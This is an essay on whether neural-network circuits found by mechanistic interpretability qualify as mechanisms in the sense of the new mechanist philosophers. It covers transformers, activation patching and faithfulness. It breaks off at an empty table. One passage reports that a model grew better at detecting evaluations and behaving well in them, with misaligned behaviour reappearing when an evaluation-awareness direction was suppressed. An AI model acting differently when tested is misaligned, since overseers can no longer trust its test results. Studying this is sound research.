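# When a neural circuit counts as a mechanism: the criteria of Machamer, Darden and Craver, and of Glennan

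## What is a neural circuit, and what is at stake in calling it a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Its best-known products are circuits, which are small sets of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Much of the literature treats circuits as mechanisms, or as descriptions of mechanisms. In the philosophy of science, "mechanism" has a fairly demanding meaning. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers that includes Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and Stuart Glennan, hold that a mechanism consists of parts whose organized activities produce a phenomenon. They describe what a mechanism is but give no set of tests for identifying one.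 Deciding whether a circuit in a language model qualifies therefore requires matching researchers' experiments to the philosophical criteria, and any such matching is an interpretation of what the philosophers wrote.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on there is one vector per position in the text, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

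$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ holds the vectors for the input tokens, $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the two kinds of component in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after that layer's attention step. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The sum is what makes circuit research practicable, since an experimenter can subtract one component's contribution and put another in its place. The effects do not add up so neatly, because later components take the stream as their input and respond to whatever the earlier ones wrote there.

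Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. The match between the query at one position and the keys at the others fixes where the head draws its information from:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In a language model that generates text from left to right, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The head averages the values using those weights, and a fourth matrix converts the result into an addition to the stream. A claim about a head therefore has two parts, where it attends and what it adds to the stream, and each needs its own evidence.

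The MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix; the intermediate numbers are its neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers turned to features. In this literature, a feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction in the space of possible vectors, that corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues report that MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention routes information.

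At the last position, a final matrix converts the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to sum to one gives the probabilities. Experimenters often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A difference of 2 makes the right answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure is useful for studying how the network chooses between "Paris" and "Berlin" rather than how it arrives at a city.

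### Circuits and faithfulness

We can draw a transformer's whole computation as a graph whose nodes are components and whose directed edges show the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph of that graph. The nodes may be heads and MLP layers, or something finer such as features. The induction circuit is a small example. When the text contains "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer writes information about the preceding word, "cat", at the position of "sat". A head in a later layer matches the second "cat" to that information, attends to "sat", and raises the logit for "sat" as the next word.

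To check a circuit, researchers keep its components running, replace the output of everything else, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Let $m$ be some measure of performance, say the average logit difference over a set of prompts. The usual formula for faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ the score when only the circuit is left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when everything is replaced. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the fully replaced model 0.5. Faithfulness is then 2.8 / 3.5, or 0.8. The value can exceed 1 if the components left out were working against the right answer. Some papers report the plain gap between $m(M)$ and $m(C)$ instead.

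This formula doesn't refer to what any component does. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behaviour, and they treat a circuit as a way of describing one. Yet they note that researchers looking for the circuit behind a capability count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset of queries that exercise the capability. A subgraph can pass that test even if nobody knows what its heads do.

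### Ablation and activation patching

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the missing components. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled because there is nothing special about an activation of zero. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, zero ablation removes that vector and may disrupt later layers whose weights developed in its presence, whereas mean ablation keeps it and removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input. Because the network produced that value itself, later layers are less likely to receive something wholly unlike their usual input.

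Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The capital of France is", and the experimenter stores all the activations. The corrupted run uses "The capital of Germany is". The third run repeats the Germany prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the component carries information that makes a difference to the answer.

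Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" is +4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to +1.2. The patch has moved the output 4.2 of the 7 units between the two runs, so this head alone restores 60 per cent of the behaviour. Another head might restore 55 per cent. These shares need not sum to 100 per cent, because the heads may affect the output through one another.

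The choice of the second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark and recall its location. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the components that register the language, but may miss those that recall the fact, since both prompts use them in the same way.

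The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If component C fires only when both A and B do, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C fires when either A or B does, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information lay elsewhere. The first toy circuit is a counterexample,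 since A carries relevant information but denoising it alone changes nothing.

The details of the procedure are a further source of trouble. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations, and gave tentative evidence that some corruptions make the model behave abnormally. A finding that a component "matters" is always relative to the prompts contrasted, the direction of patching and the metric.

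### The word "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's name to Chris Olah rather than to the new mechanists. Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing a series of articles on circuits in image-recognition networks in March 2020. At that time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification, and doubts about them were growing. Olah has said that he coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. In 2021 his group, by then at Anthropic, compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into human-readable source code.

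Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses of "mechanistic". The strictest requires causal mechanisms, found in the network's intermediate representations, that explain all or part of how the network gets from input to output. A looser technical use covers any description of a model's internals. A social use depends on whether a paper's authors belong to the community that grew up around Olah's programme, and the loosest use covers any research on the interpretability of AI. On the social use, two papers with the same method can differ in whether they are mechanistic, so it cannot help decide whether a circuit is a mechanism.

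Even in the strict use, as Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it, a causal mechanism is only a function that turns some variables of a causal model into others. This definition does not mention parts or their arrangement. A few researchers also require a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. The discovery of induction heads does not meet that standard, because it does not explain how the network identifies a repeating pattern or how the prediction follows once the head has attended to the right place.

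Philosophers have since made explicit the connection implied by the name. Millière and Buckner combine Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanistic explanation with the interventionist theory of causation associated with James Woodward. On that theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Patching experiments fit this theory well because they consist of such interventions. Millière and Buckner also warn against mistaking a redescription for an explanation. One could write out a language model exactly as a single mathematical function and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does in a given context.

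Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and define which explanations belong to the field. An explanation qualifies if it concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, refers to real entities rather than convenient fictions, can turn out false, and is "causal-mechanistic", meaning that it traces the steps from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. The formula given earlier measures only behavioural faithfulness.

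### What hangs on the label

The dispute over whether to call a circuit a mechanism matters because a described mechanism supports predictions that a list of important components does not. For example, in a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies the previous token, "Nobel", to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". An experimenter who has only the noising results knows that the head, the neuron and the two input words are all necessary, and can predict that disabling any of them again, on similar prompts, will spoil the completion.

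The full description supports predictions that are not in the list. Since the head copies only the token immediately before, inserting a word between "Nobel" and "Peace" should stop this circuit from working. Copying the head's output from a run on "Nobel Peace" into a run on "world Peace" should produce "Prize", but copying it into a run on two random words should not, because the neuron also needs "Peace". The list alone does not justify these predictions because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching results cover only the distribution of prompts that the experimenter used.

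People most want interpretability in cases like this. Barez and colleagues name detecting intentions that outputs conceal, proving that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. They also acknowledge that validating a mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control over the behaviour. Other components may compensate for an intervention, and a method that steers one model may not work on another. A mechanism is better evidence about new situations than a list is, but it is not proof.

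Some of the field's leading practitioners think it matters little whether a circuit counts as a mechanism. In 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that whether it is one is the wrong question. It proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete problems that stand in for the real goal and give empirical feedback. Its main example is work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0 per cent misalignment on the company's existing tests but had also become much better at detecting tests and behaving well in them. When the researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated,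 misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. They derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

The example does show that partial understanding can be enough, but only for one model and one intervention, and the case for mechanisms has always concerned later models too. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes that case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that people who know why a safety technique works have some idea of when it will stop working, and are more likely to have learned something that holds for later and quite different systems. He compares the alternative to fixing broken software by toggling settings until the fault goes away. Gao supports this claim only by analogy, and offers no case in which knowing a circuit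 helped anyone foresee a failure. He does have evidence that circuits are getting simpler. His team trained new models with sparse connections and explained behaviours in them with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the earlier circuit came from an existing model that nobody had built to be easy to interpret.

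A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the ambition is coherent. To be sure of any answer about a network, the commenter argued, one would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it that might overturn the answer, and no person can survey that much detail. The commenter also asked how the goal would differ from the pragmatic programme if it shrank to finding explanations that are merely more robust than the alternatives. In practice, the difference may be small. Google DeepMind accepts understanding as a goal as long as it leads to predictions that could fail. Its example is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations mediates its refusal of harmful requests. If so, the model should comply with such requests once the direction is removed. We can predict this only because the claim specifies what the direction does. If we knew only that the direction was "important",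 we could not predict which way the behaviour would change.

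## What do Machamer, Darden and Craver, and Glennan require of a mechanism?

The claim that one direction mediates refusal is about what the direction does, so a test can show it to be false. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) built their account of explanation on claims about what things do. They worked from neurobiology and molecular biology, suspected that the account would fit many other sciences, and left open whether it covers cognitive and social mechanisms. They mentioned computers only in passing. They said that a biologist can write an algorithm to represent how the order of bases in DNA fixes the order of amino acids in a protein, and that the algorithm becomes an actual mechanism, of a very different kind, once hardware runs it. So they had no objection in principle to mechanisms in computing systems, although they tested their account only on biology.

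### The definition of 2000

Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to termination conditions. One of their main examples is chemical signalling between neurons. One neuron releases a neurotransmitter, which diffuses across the gap between the cells and binds to receptors on the second neuron. The second neuron then depolarizes, meaning that its inside becomes less negative relative to the outside.

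The entities are the things that act: the neurons, the transmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are what they do, named by verbs such as "release", "diffuse", "bind" and "depolarize". An entity can engage in an activity only if it has suitable properties. The transmitter, for example, binds to the receptor because of the structure and electrical charges of both. Organization covers the location, structure and orientation of the entities, and the order, rate and duration of the activities. If two healthy neurons are too far apart, they cannot signal in this way even though all the right entities are present, because diffusion works only over a short distance.

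Set-up conditions are an idealized snapshot of the moment at which the description begins. The paper details them for the sodium channels in a neuron's membrane. A neuron at rest is at roughly −70 millivolts. Each channel is a protein with a corkscrew-shaped section, which carries evenly spaced positive charges, and a charged hairpin turn. A wave of depolarization arriving along the nerve fibre repels the positive charges, the corkscrew rotates, and a pore opens through the membrane. The hairpin moves into the pore, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium ions. Sodium enters, and the inside of the cell becomes positive, peaking at about +50 millivolts. The rise in sodium and voltage is the termination condition.

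Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output" for the two ends of this process. The shape of the channel is part of the starting conditions because it helps explain why the next step happens, but it does not enter the mechanism from outside. Nor does a mechanism have to release anything when it finishes. A termination condition is an endpoint that people single out, either because they wanted to understand it or because they regard it as the close of one unified process. Machamer and colleagues consider a description that consists only of inputs, outputs and changes of state impoverished, even if every item in it is correct. Faithfulness scores for circuits compare only outputs, so they provide evidence about the start and end conditions in this definition but not about the steps between them.

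Machamer, Darden and Craver also require a mechanism to be "regular", meaning that it works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part. They say it is regular because each stage brings about the next.

### Why activities as well as entities?

Machamer and colleagues call themselves dualists about entities and activities, and they argue against philosophers who keep only one of the two. Some of these philosophers describe the world as things with properties and capacities, and treat talk of activities as a way of talking about these. Machamer and colleagues reply that one must identify an activity before one can identify a capacity. We know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, for example, only because we know that it relieves them. Other philosophers take processes as basic and try to reduce things to them. Machamer and colleagues reply that they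 know of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology that is not the activity of some entity.

The aspirin argument is weaker than they suggest. It concerns how people find out about capacities, so someone could accept it and still hold that capacities are all there is. Their argument about description is better. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that "cause" is a very general word and becomes meaningful only when a more specific verb, such as "scrape", "push" or "burn", fills it out. "Interact" is no more informative. If someone reports that a channel and an ion interact, we learn that they meet and that something changes, but not how the change comes about. To judge a circuit, it is enough to accept the demand for specific verbs without settling the metaphysics.

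An account that relies on activities needs a way to tell them apart. Machamer, Darden and Craver distinguish them by where and when they occur, their rate and duration, and the kinds of entities and properties that engage in them. They add mode of operation (contact or action at a distance), direction, polarity (attraction alone, or attraction and repulsion), energy requirements and range. Energy has no obvious use in describing an attention head that adds a vector to the residual stream, but polarity has a close counterpart, since a head can raise or lower a token's logit.

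Following the same emphasis, Machamer and colleagues prefer to describe a function as a role, meaning what an entity's activity contributes to the mechanism it belongs to. People often speak of a function as a property instead, as when they say that the heart "has" the function of pumping blood. On the role view, pumping blood is the heart's function because it helps the circulatory system deliver oxygen and nutrients to the body. Calling an activity a function therefore places it in a mechanism that one already has reason to care about, and studying a component in isolation can show what it does without showing its role.

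### Arrows, gaps and stopping points

If we represent a mechanism as A→B→C, the explanation lies in the arrows, each of which stands for an activity by which one stage brings about the next. In the synapse, let A be the release of the transmitter, B its binding to the receptors and C the depolarization of the second cell. The arrow from A to B stands for diffusion, and the arrow from B to C stands for the opening of channels in the membrane and the flow of ions through them. An experimenter who has shown only that C never happens when a drug blocks B has good evidence that some arrow leads from B to C, but cannot yet name the activity it stands for. A complete description specifies the activity for every arrow, and Machamer and colleagues call the resulting property productive continuity. The stages can form a single line, but they can also fork, join or cycle.

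The arrows in a mechanism diagram could be broken down into further stages indefinitely, since even the opening of a channel has stages of its own. Mechanisms are also nested. The activation of the sodium channel is a component of depolarization, which is a component of neurotransmission. In practice, a description "bottoms out" in entities and activities that researchers in a field accept as unproblematic. In molecular biology and neurobiology, the entities are large molecules, small molecules and ions. The activities are of four kinds: mechanical ones such as turning and fitting, electro-chemical ones such as attracting and bonding, energetic ones such as diffusion, and electro-magnetic ones such as the conduction of impulses. Biologists in 1999 did not typically take chemical bonds down to the quantum level, though Machamer, Darden and Craver allow that some problem might require it. They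 also concede that these activities are privileged because researchers have come to find them intelligible, not because of any logical argument.

Few published descriptions of mechanisms are complete, so the paper distinguishes two kinds of incomplete description. A mechanism schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism that leaves out detail scientists could supply. "DNA→RNA→protein" omits nearly everything about how a cell copies and reads its genes, but a biologist who fills in a particular sequence of bases can use it to predict the order of amino acids in the protein. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) notes that scientists mark such gaps with question marks or with filler words such as "activate", "cause" and "inhibitor". It also suggests that the distinction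 is too sharp, because completeness comes in degrees.

Abstraction is different from scope. In some RNA viruses the schema is just "RNA→protein", which is as abstract as the standard schema but applies to far fewer organisms. Similarly, a diagram of a circuit in one language model could be very abstract but not apply to any other model.

Research on how cells make proteins provides examples of two ways a description of a mechanism can fall short. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the process took place and where the cell got the energy for it. The diagram was only a sketch, because it lacked the most important step, the one that puts the amino acids in order. A year later James Watson adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow to supply an activity that would order them. He proposed that RNA has holes, each with a shape fixed by the surrounding bases,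 into which different amino acids fit. Neighbouring amino acids would then bond to form the protein. Watson's proposal had suitable entities and activities and agreed with the evidence then available, but it was false. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, which made up most of the cell's RNA, hardly differs between species whose DNA differs greatly, so it could not contain the variety of holes that different proteins would need. The ordering depends on messenger RNA, whose bases form hydrogen bonds with those of the transfer RNAs that carry the amino acids.

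Machamer and colleagues accept that Watson's account made protein synthesis intelligible, since it showed how the process might work. On their view, a description can be intelligible without being true. A description of a circuit could name an activity at every step and still describe something the network does not do. A finished description has productive continuity, but we can find out whether it is true only through experiments.

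### From laws to invariance

Glennan (1996), in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, starts from the metaphysics of causation and argues that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. He defines a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". These laws can be very local, such as the rules by which the parts of a Coke machine affect one another. On his account, mechanisms in turn explain every law except the fundamental laws of physics. Critics have called the theory circular because it explains causation in terms of mechanisms, whose definition already includes causal laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glennan replies that many rival theories share this flaw.

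The reliance on laws found little support. Machamer and colleagues object that biology has few suitable ones. Ohm's law describes some aspects of neurotransmission, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Woodward (2002) raises the same objection in *What Is a Mechanism?* about a block sliding down a slope, where laws ought to be easy to find. The friction on the block follows the rule $F = \mu N$, where $N$ is the force pressing the block against the surface and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Unlike Maxwell's equations, this rule is only approximate, and anyone can break it by greasing the surface or rubbing it with sandpaper.

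If such rules are not laws, something else must separate them from accidental correlations. Woodward's example is a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because falling air pressure affects both, but the reading has no influence on the weather. Woodward distinguishes the two cases by means of interventions. An intervention on one variable is a change to it that can affect a second variable only through the first. If we set the barometer's reading with a random number generator, its correlation with storms disappears. But if we press the block down harder, friction increases as the rule predicts, at least within limits. Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it continues to hold under some interventions, though not necessarily all. An invariant generalization may have exceptions or apply only in a small region of space and time.

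Glennan made a similar change in *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation* (Glennan, 2002), published the same year. He kept the complex system and its interacting parts, but now characterized the interactions by "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". A change-relating generalization links changes in one part to changes in another. Such generalizations suit neural networks better than laws do. Exact equations govern every component of a trained model, but further training would alter their weights, so they resemble the friction rule more than a law of nature.

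Invariance also covers cases that are hard to describe in terms of activities. When the bacterium *E. coli* has no lactose, a repressor protein binds to its DNA and blocks the genes for the enzymes that digest lactose. When lactose is present, the cell turns some of it into allolactose, which binds to the repressor and disables it, so the genes become active. Allolactose thus switches on enzyme production by stopping the repressor from preventing it. No energy passes from the allolactose to the enzymes in any obvious way, and Woodward finds no activity on Machamer and colleagues' list that covers the whole relation, but he can still say that intervening on the lactose changes enzyme production.

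A defender of activities could answer that every individual step does fall under some activity, such as binding or blocking. Woodward replies that a chain of productive steps is not always productive as a whole, and cites a well-known counterexample from Michael McDermott. A dog bites off a man's right forefinger, so the next day he uses his left hand to press a detonator, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the detonator with that hand caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. The same problem can arise in circuits, so researchers who have identified an activity for every arrow in a diagram still have to check that the first step makes a difference to the last.

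### The minimal definition and the question of regularity

By the 2010s at least five definitions were in circulation, and Glennan and others looked for what they had in common. Glennan's 2017 book defines a mechanism as entities, or parts, with activities and interactions "organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". He calls this minimal mechanism. Because it includes both activities and interactions, it ends the dispute between the 1996 and 2000 definitions without choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one can interpret the definition's abstract terms strictly or loosely, as needed.

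Glennan held throughout his work that every mechanism is a mechanism for some behaviour. Some philosophers call this principle Glennan's Law, although the biologist Stuart Kauffman stated it earlier, in 1971. The principle determines a mechanism's boundaries. A car contains separate mechanisms for braking, propulsion and playing music, and a part belongs to one of them only if it is relevant to that mechanism's behaviour. The phrase "the mechanism in layer 9" therefore doesn't identify anything until one specifies what behaviour the mechanism is for and under what conditions that behaviour begins and ends.

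The minimal definition omits regularity, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. On a strict reading of the 2000 definition, a mechanism has to work repeatedly, and deciding how often is enough is rather arbitrary. This reading also excludes the mechanism that historians say led to the First World War, since it worked only once. The original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a milder reading, on which a mechanism is regular if it would probably do the same thing again under exactly the same conditions. Even this excludes mechanisms that usually fail. Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein have used the regularity requirement to argue that the definition cannot accommodate natural selection, which might produce quite different forms of life if history ran again.

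For a trained network, the milder reading is easy to satisfy. The same prompt, with the same weights and no deliberate randomness, produces the same activations every time. It is harder to decide which different prompts count as the same conditions, and none of the definitions specifies this. Beate Krickel has proposed the converse requirement, that when the phenomenon occurs, the mechanism was typically acting. This requirement would be informative about circuits, because a model might complete a type of sentence correctly on 1,000 prompts but use the published circuit on only 600 of them. The circuit would then work regularly but still be an incomplete account of the behaviour.

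### How independent must the parts be?

In 1996 Glennan required that parts not only contribute to the whole but also have a "robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism", so that one could, at least in principle, take a part out and study its properties elsewhere. A gear easily meets this requirement, which guards against parts that exist only as labels in a diagram, such as a "decision module" that a psychologist added because the diagram seemed to need one.

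Many biological parts would fail this demand. Some fall apart when they leave their surroundings, and some components of biochemical mechanisms exist only briefly. Both versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry say the demand may be too strong, and in 2002 Glennan himself required only that a part's properties be stable as long as nobody intervenes, or that the part be stable enough to count as an object. Mechanists also don't require a part to be in one place, since the components of many brain mechanisms are widely distributed. This matters for features, most of which are spread over many neurons.

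The 1996 demand that parts be removable is ambiguous when applied to an attention head. In one sense a head is easy to remove, since a researcher can copy its four matrices into a file, feed them vectors and record the output. But what the head does with a vector depends on what earlier layers have added to it, and the effect of the head's output depends on later layers. Outside the network, the head still has exact mathematical properties but may no longer perform an activity such as copying a name. A sensible test would be whether the head does the same thing in the same network on another kind of input.

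Woodward's own requirement is about change rather than removal. He calls a system modular if it is possible in principle to change how one component behaves without necessarily changing how the others do. The block on the slope shows what he means. Gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of $mg\sin\varphi$, where $m$ is its mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\varphi$ the angle of the slope. Friction resists with $\mu N$, and here $N = mg\cos\varphi$. Dividing the net force by the mass gives the acceleration:

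$$a = g\sin\varphi - \mu g\cos\varphi.$$

On a 30-degree slope, with $\mu = 0.2$ and $g = 9.8\ \text{m/s}^2$, the block accelerates at about $3.2\ \text{m/s}^2$. Grease that lowers $\mu$ to 0.05 raises the acceleration to about $4.5\ \text{m/s}^2$ but doesn't change the rule for gravity. Moving the slope to a planet with half the gravity halves the pull on the block. It also halves $N$, and therefore the friction, but friction still equals $\mu N$. Because changing either rule leaves the other intact, we can calculate the acceleration with both changes, about $2.2\ \text{m/s}^2$, without doing the experiment.

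Ablating a head violates modularity only if it changes the rule by which later heads turn inputs into outputs. Later heads almost always receive different vectors after an ablation and so produce different outputs, but this is not a violation if they would still produce the same outputs from the same vectors. Woodward regards a violation as a sign that the proposed division into parts is wrong.

The lactose genes satisfied the condition in real experiments. Biologists replaced the gene that makes the repressor with a mutant that makes none, and the bacteria produced the digestive enzymes at full levels with or without lactose. The model predicts this if the mutation doesn't change the rules for the other genes. In another experiment, they introduced a DNA fragment carrying working copies of the repressor gene and one of the enzyme genes into cells that had neither. The cells made the enzyme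 for a while and then stopped, presumably because enough repressor had built up to block its production. If lactose had acted directly on the enzyme genes, the results would have been different.

Woodward sets a necessary condition on any acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe an organized set of components and give an invariant generalization for the behaviour of each, and these generalizations must be able to change independently, a requirement known as modularity. It must also let us work out from this how the overall result would change if we altered the components or their inputs. Woodward doubted that psychology meets the condition. Psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams rarely come with convincing evidence that the boxes could be modified separately, which made him sceptical that the diagrams describe real mechanisms. Circuit diagrams deserve the same scepticism until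 someone supplies that evidence. Other philosophers, including Sandra Mitchell and Nancy Cartwright, have criticized modularity requirements, and a weaker idea from Herbert Simon requires only that parts interact more strongly within a system than with things outside it. The minimal definition doesn't require modularity, so a system can be a mechanism even if its parts are only partly separable.

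### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that this account rules out too little, not that it is false. Her example is a neuron that releases transmitter at one end when, and only when, transmitter reaches its other end. The textbook explanation uses the channels, ions and membranes described above. Franklin-Hall constructs three more models that also describe organized parts changing according to principles and lead correctly from beginning to end.

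One model relies on a side effect. Suppose the membrane vibrates slightly whenever transmitter binds to it, and the vibration affects nothing else. In the model, binding precedes vibration and vibration precedes the later events. All of this is true, but the model presents a correlation as a cause, which Franklin-Hall calls a causation error. Another model cuts the neuron crosswise into four chunks. The transmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the state of the next, and so on until the last one releases transmitter. The causal order is right, but the model is useless as an explanation. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error. The third model describes the whole neuron atom by atom, in far more detail than any biologist would offer, which she calls a zooming error. She asks which mechanist principle excludes each error.

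Defenders of the activities view say that there is no informative general account of what makes an activity productive, and that scientists have to discover which activities there are. She argues that, if so, we can reject the vibrating membrane only by saying that competent scientists do not list it as an activity. Mechanists who borrow Woodward's theory can give a better reason, which is that stopping the vibration would change nothing downstream. But then an independent theory of causation rules out the vibration, and the mechanists' own contribution has to lie in what they say about parts and levels.

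Craver has given the fullest account of good parts. He says they should be detectable by several independent methods, usable to change other things, present under normal conditions, and stable in their properties. Quarter-neurons meet the first three criteria. Franklin-Hall argues that the fourth, stability, excludes either too little or too much. Nearly everything is stable in some respect, and if we insist on the most stable parts, we are left with the entities of fundamental physics. She also tries a compromise, which requires the properties of a part that underlie the behaviour to be stable wherever the behaviour is stable. Quarter-neurons meet this requirement too, because each transmits a signal for as long as the neuron does. They also pass Craver's test for constitutive relevance, which requires that changing the part changes the whole and that changing the whole changes the part.

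The stricter requirements from Glennan and Woodward do not help much either. A length of nerve fibre can conduct impulses after being cut out of an animal, so a piece of neuron has some reality apart from its place. A researcher could also alter the channels in one quarter and leave the other three alone, which is all that modularity seems to need. Similarly, one could divide a 12-layer transformer into four parts of three layers each. Each part would affect the next, and a researcher could retrain any one of them separately, but the description would teach us almost nothing.

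The problem of levels depends on the problem of parts. Many mechanists hold that an explanation should go down only one level, from a mechanism to its immediate components, but applying this rule requires already knowing which pieces are components. Franklin-Hall also suspects that the position is unstable, because if it is explanatory to describe a mechanism's components, it should be more explanatory to describe their components in turn, and so on down to physics.

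Mechanists can also answer the charge that the modern notion of mechanism is so broad that it is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms, which Craver helped to write, lists many things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, bare sequences of events, spatial arrangements such as a finished jigsaw, and mathematical proofs. These exclusions rule out the vibrating membrane. The entry's discussion of completeness is most useful for the other two models. It recommends asking how much a model tells us about how a mechanism works, instead of whether the model is explanatory at all. A complete model would include all of the mechanism's relevant parts and activities and nothing irrelevant. How complete a model has to be depends on its intended use.

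On this view the quarter-neuron model is a poor explanation rather than a failed one, because it contains very little information about what happens inside each quarter. This is reasonable, and it suits circuit research, where every published description is partial. The atomic model is a harder case because it contains more information than the textbook. A mechanist can prefer the textbook only by ruling most of the atomic detail irrelevant, which requires a theory of relevance. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich proposed that components are what lies causally between a mechanism's beginning and its end, but that description fits both quarter-neurons and atoms.

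Franklin-Hall's objection therefore still applies to parts and levels. It is often less of a problem for biologists, because their field already agrees to speak of channels and ions. Machamer and colleagues rely on such agreement when they let a description stop at whatever level the field does, and Franklin-Hall objects that this reports scientists' habits without explaining them. Interpretability researchers agree less about where to stop. Some choose attention heads, some neurons and others features, so researchers who claim to have found a mechanism's components need to justify their choice.

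### The requirements side by side

According to the original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. They have preferred descriptions that capture how scientists use the word. Woodward does offer a necessary condition, but only for models of mechanisms. The table below therefore reconstructs requirements from these descriptions. Nobody named in it accepts every row, so a circuit that fails one row fails by the standards of the people named in that row, but perhaps not by anyone else's.

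| Requirement | Who holds it | Who weakens, omits or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
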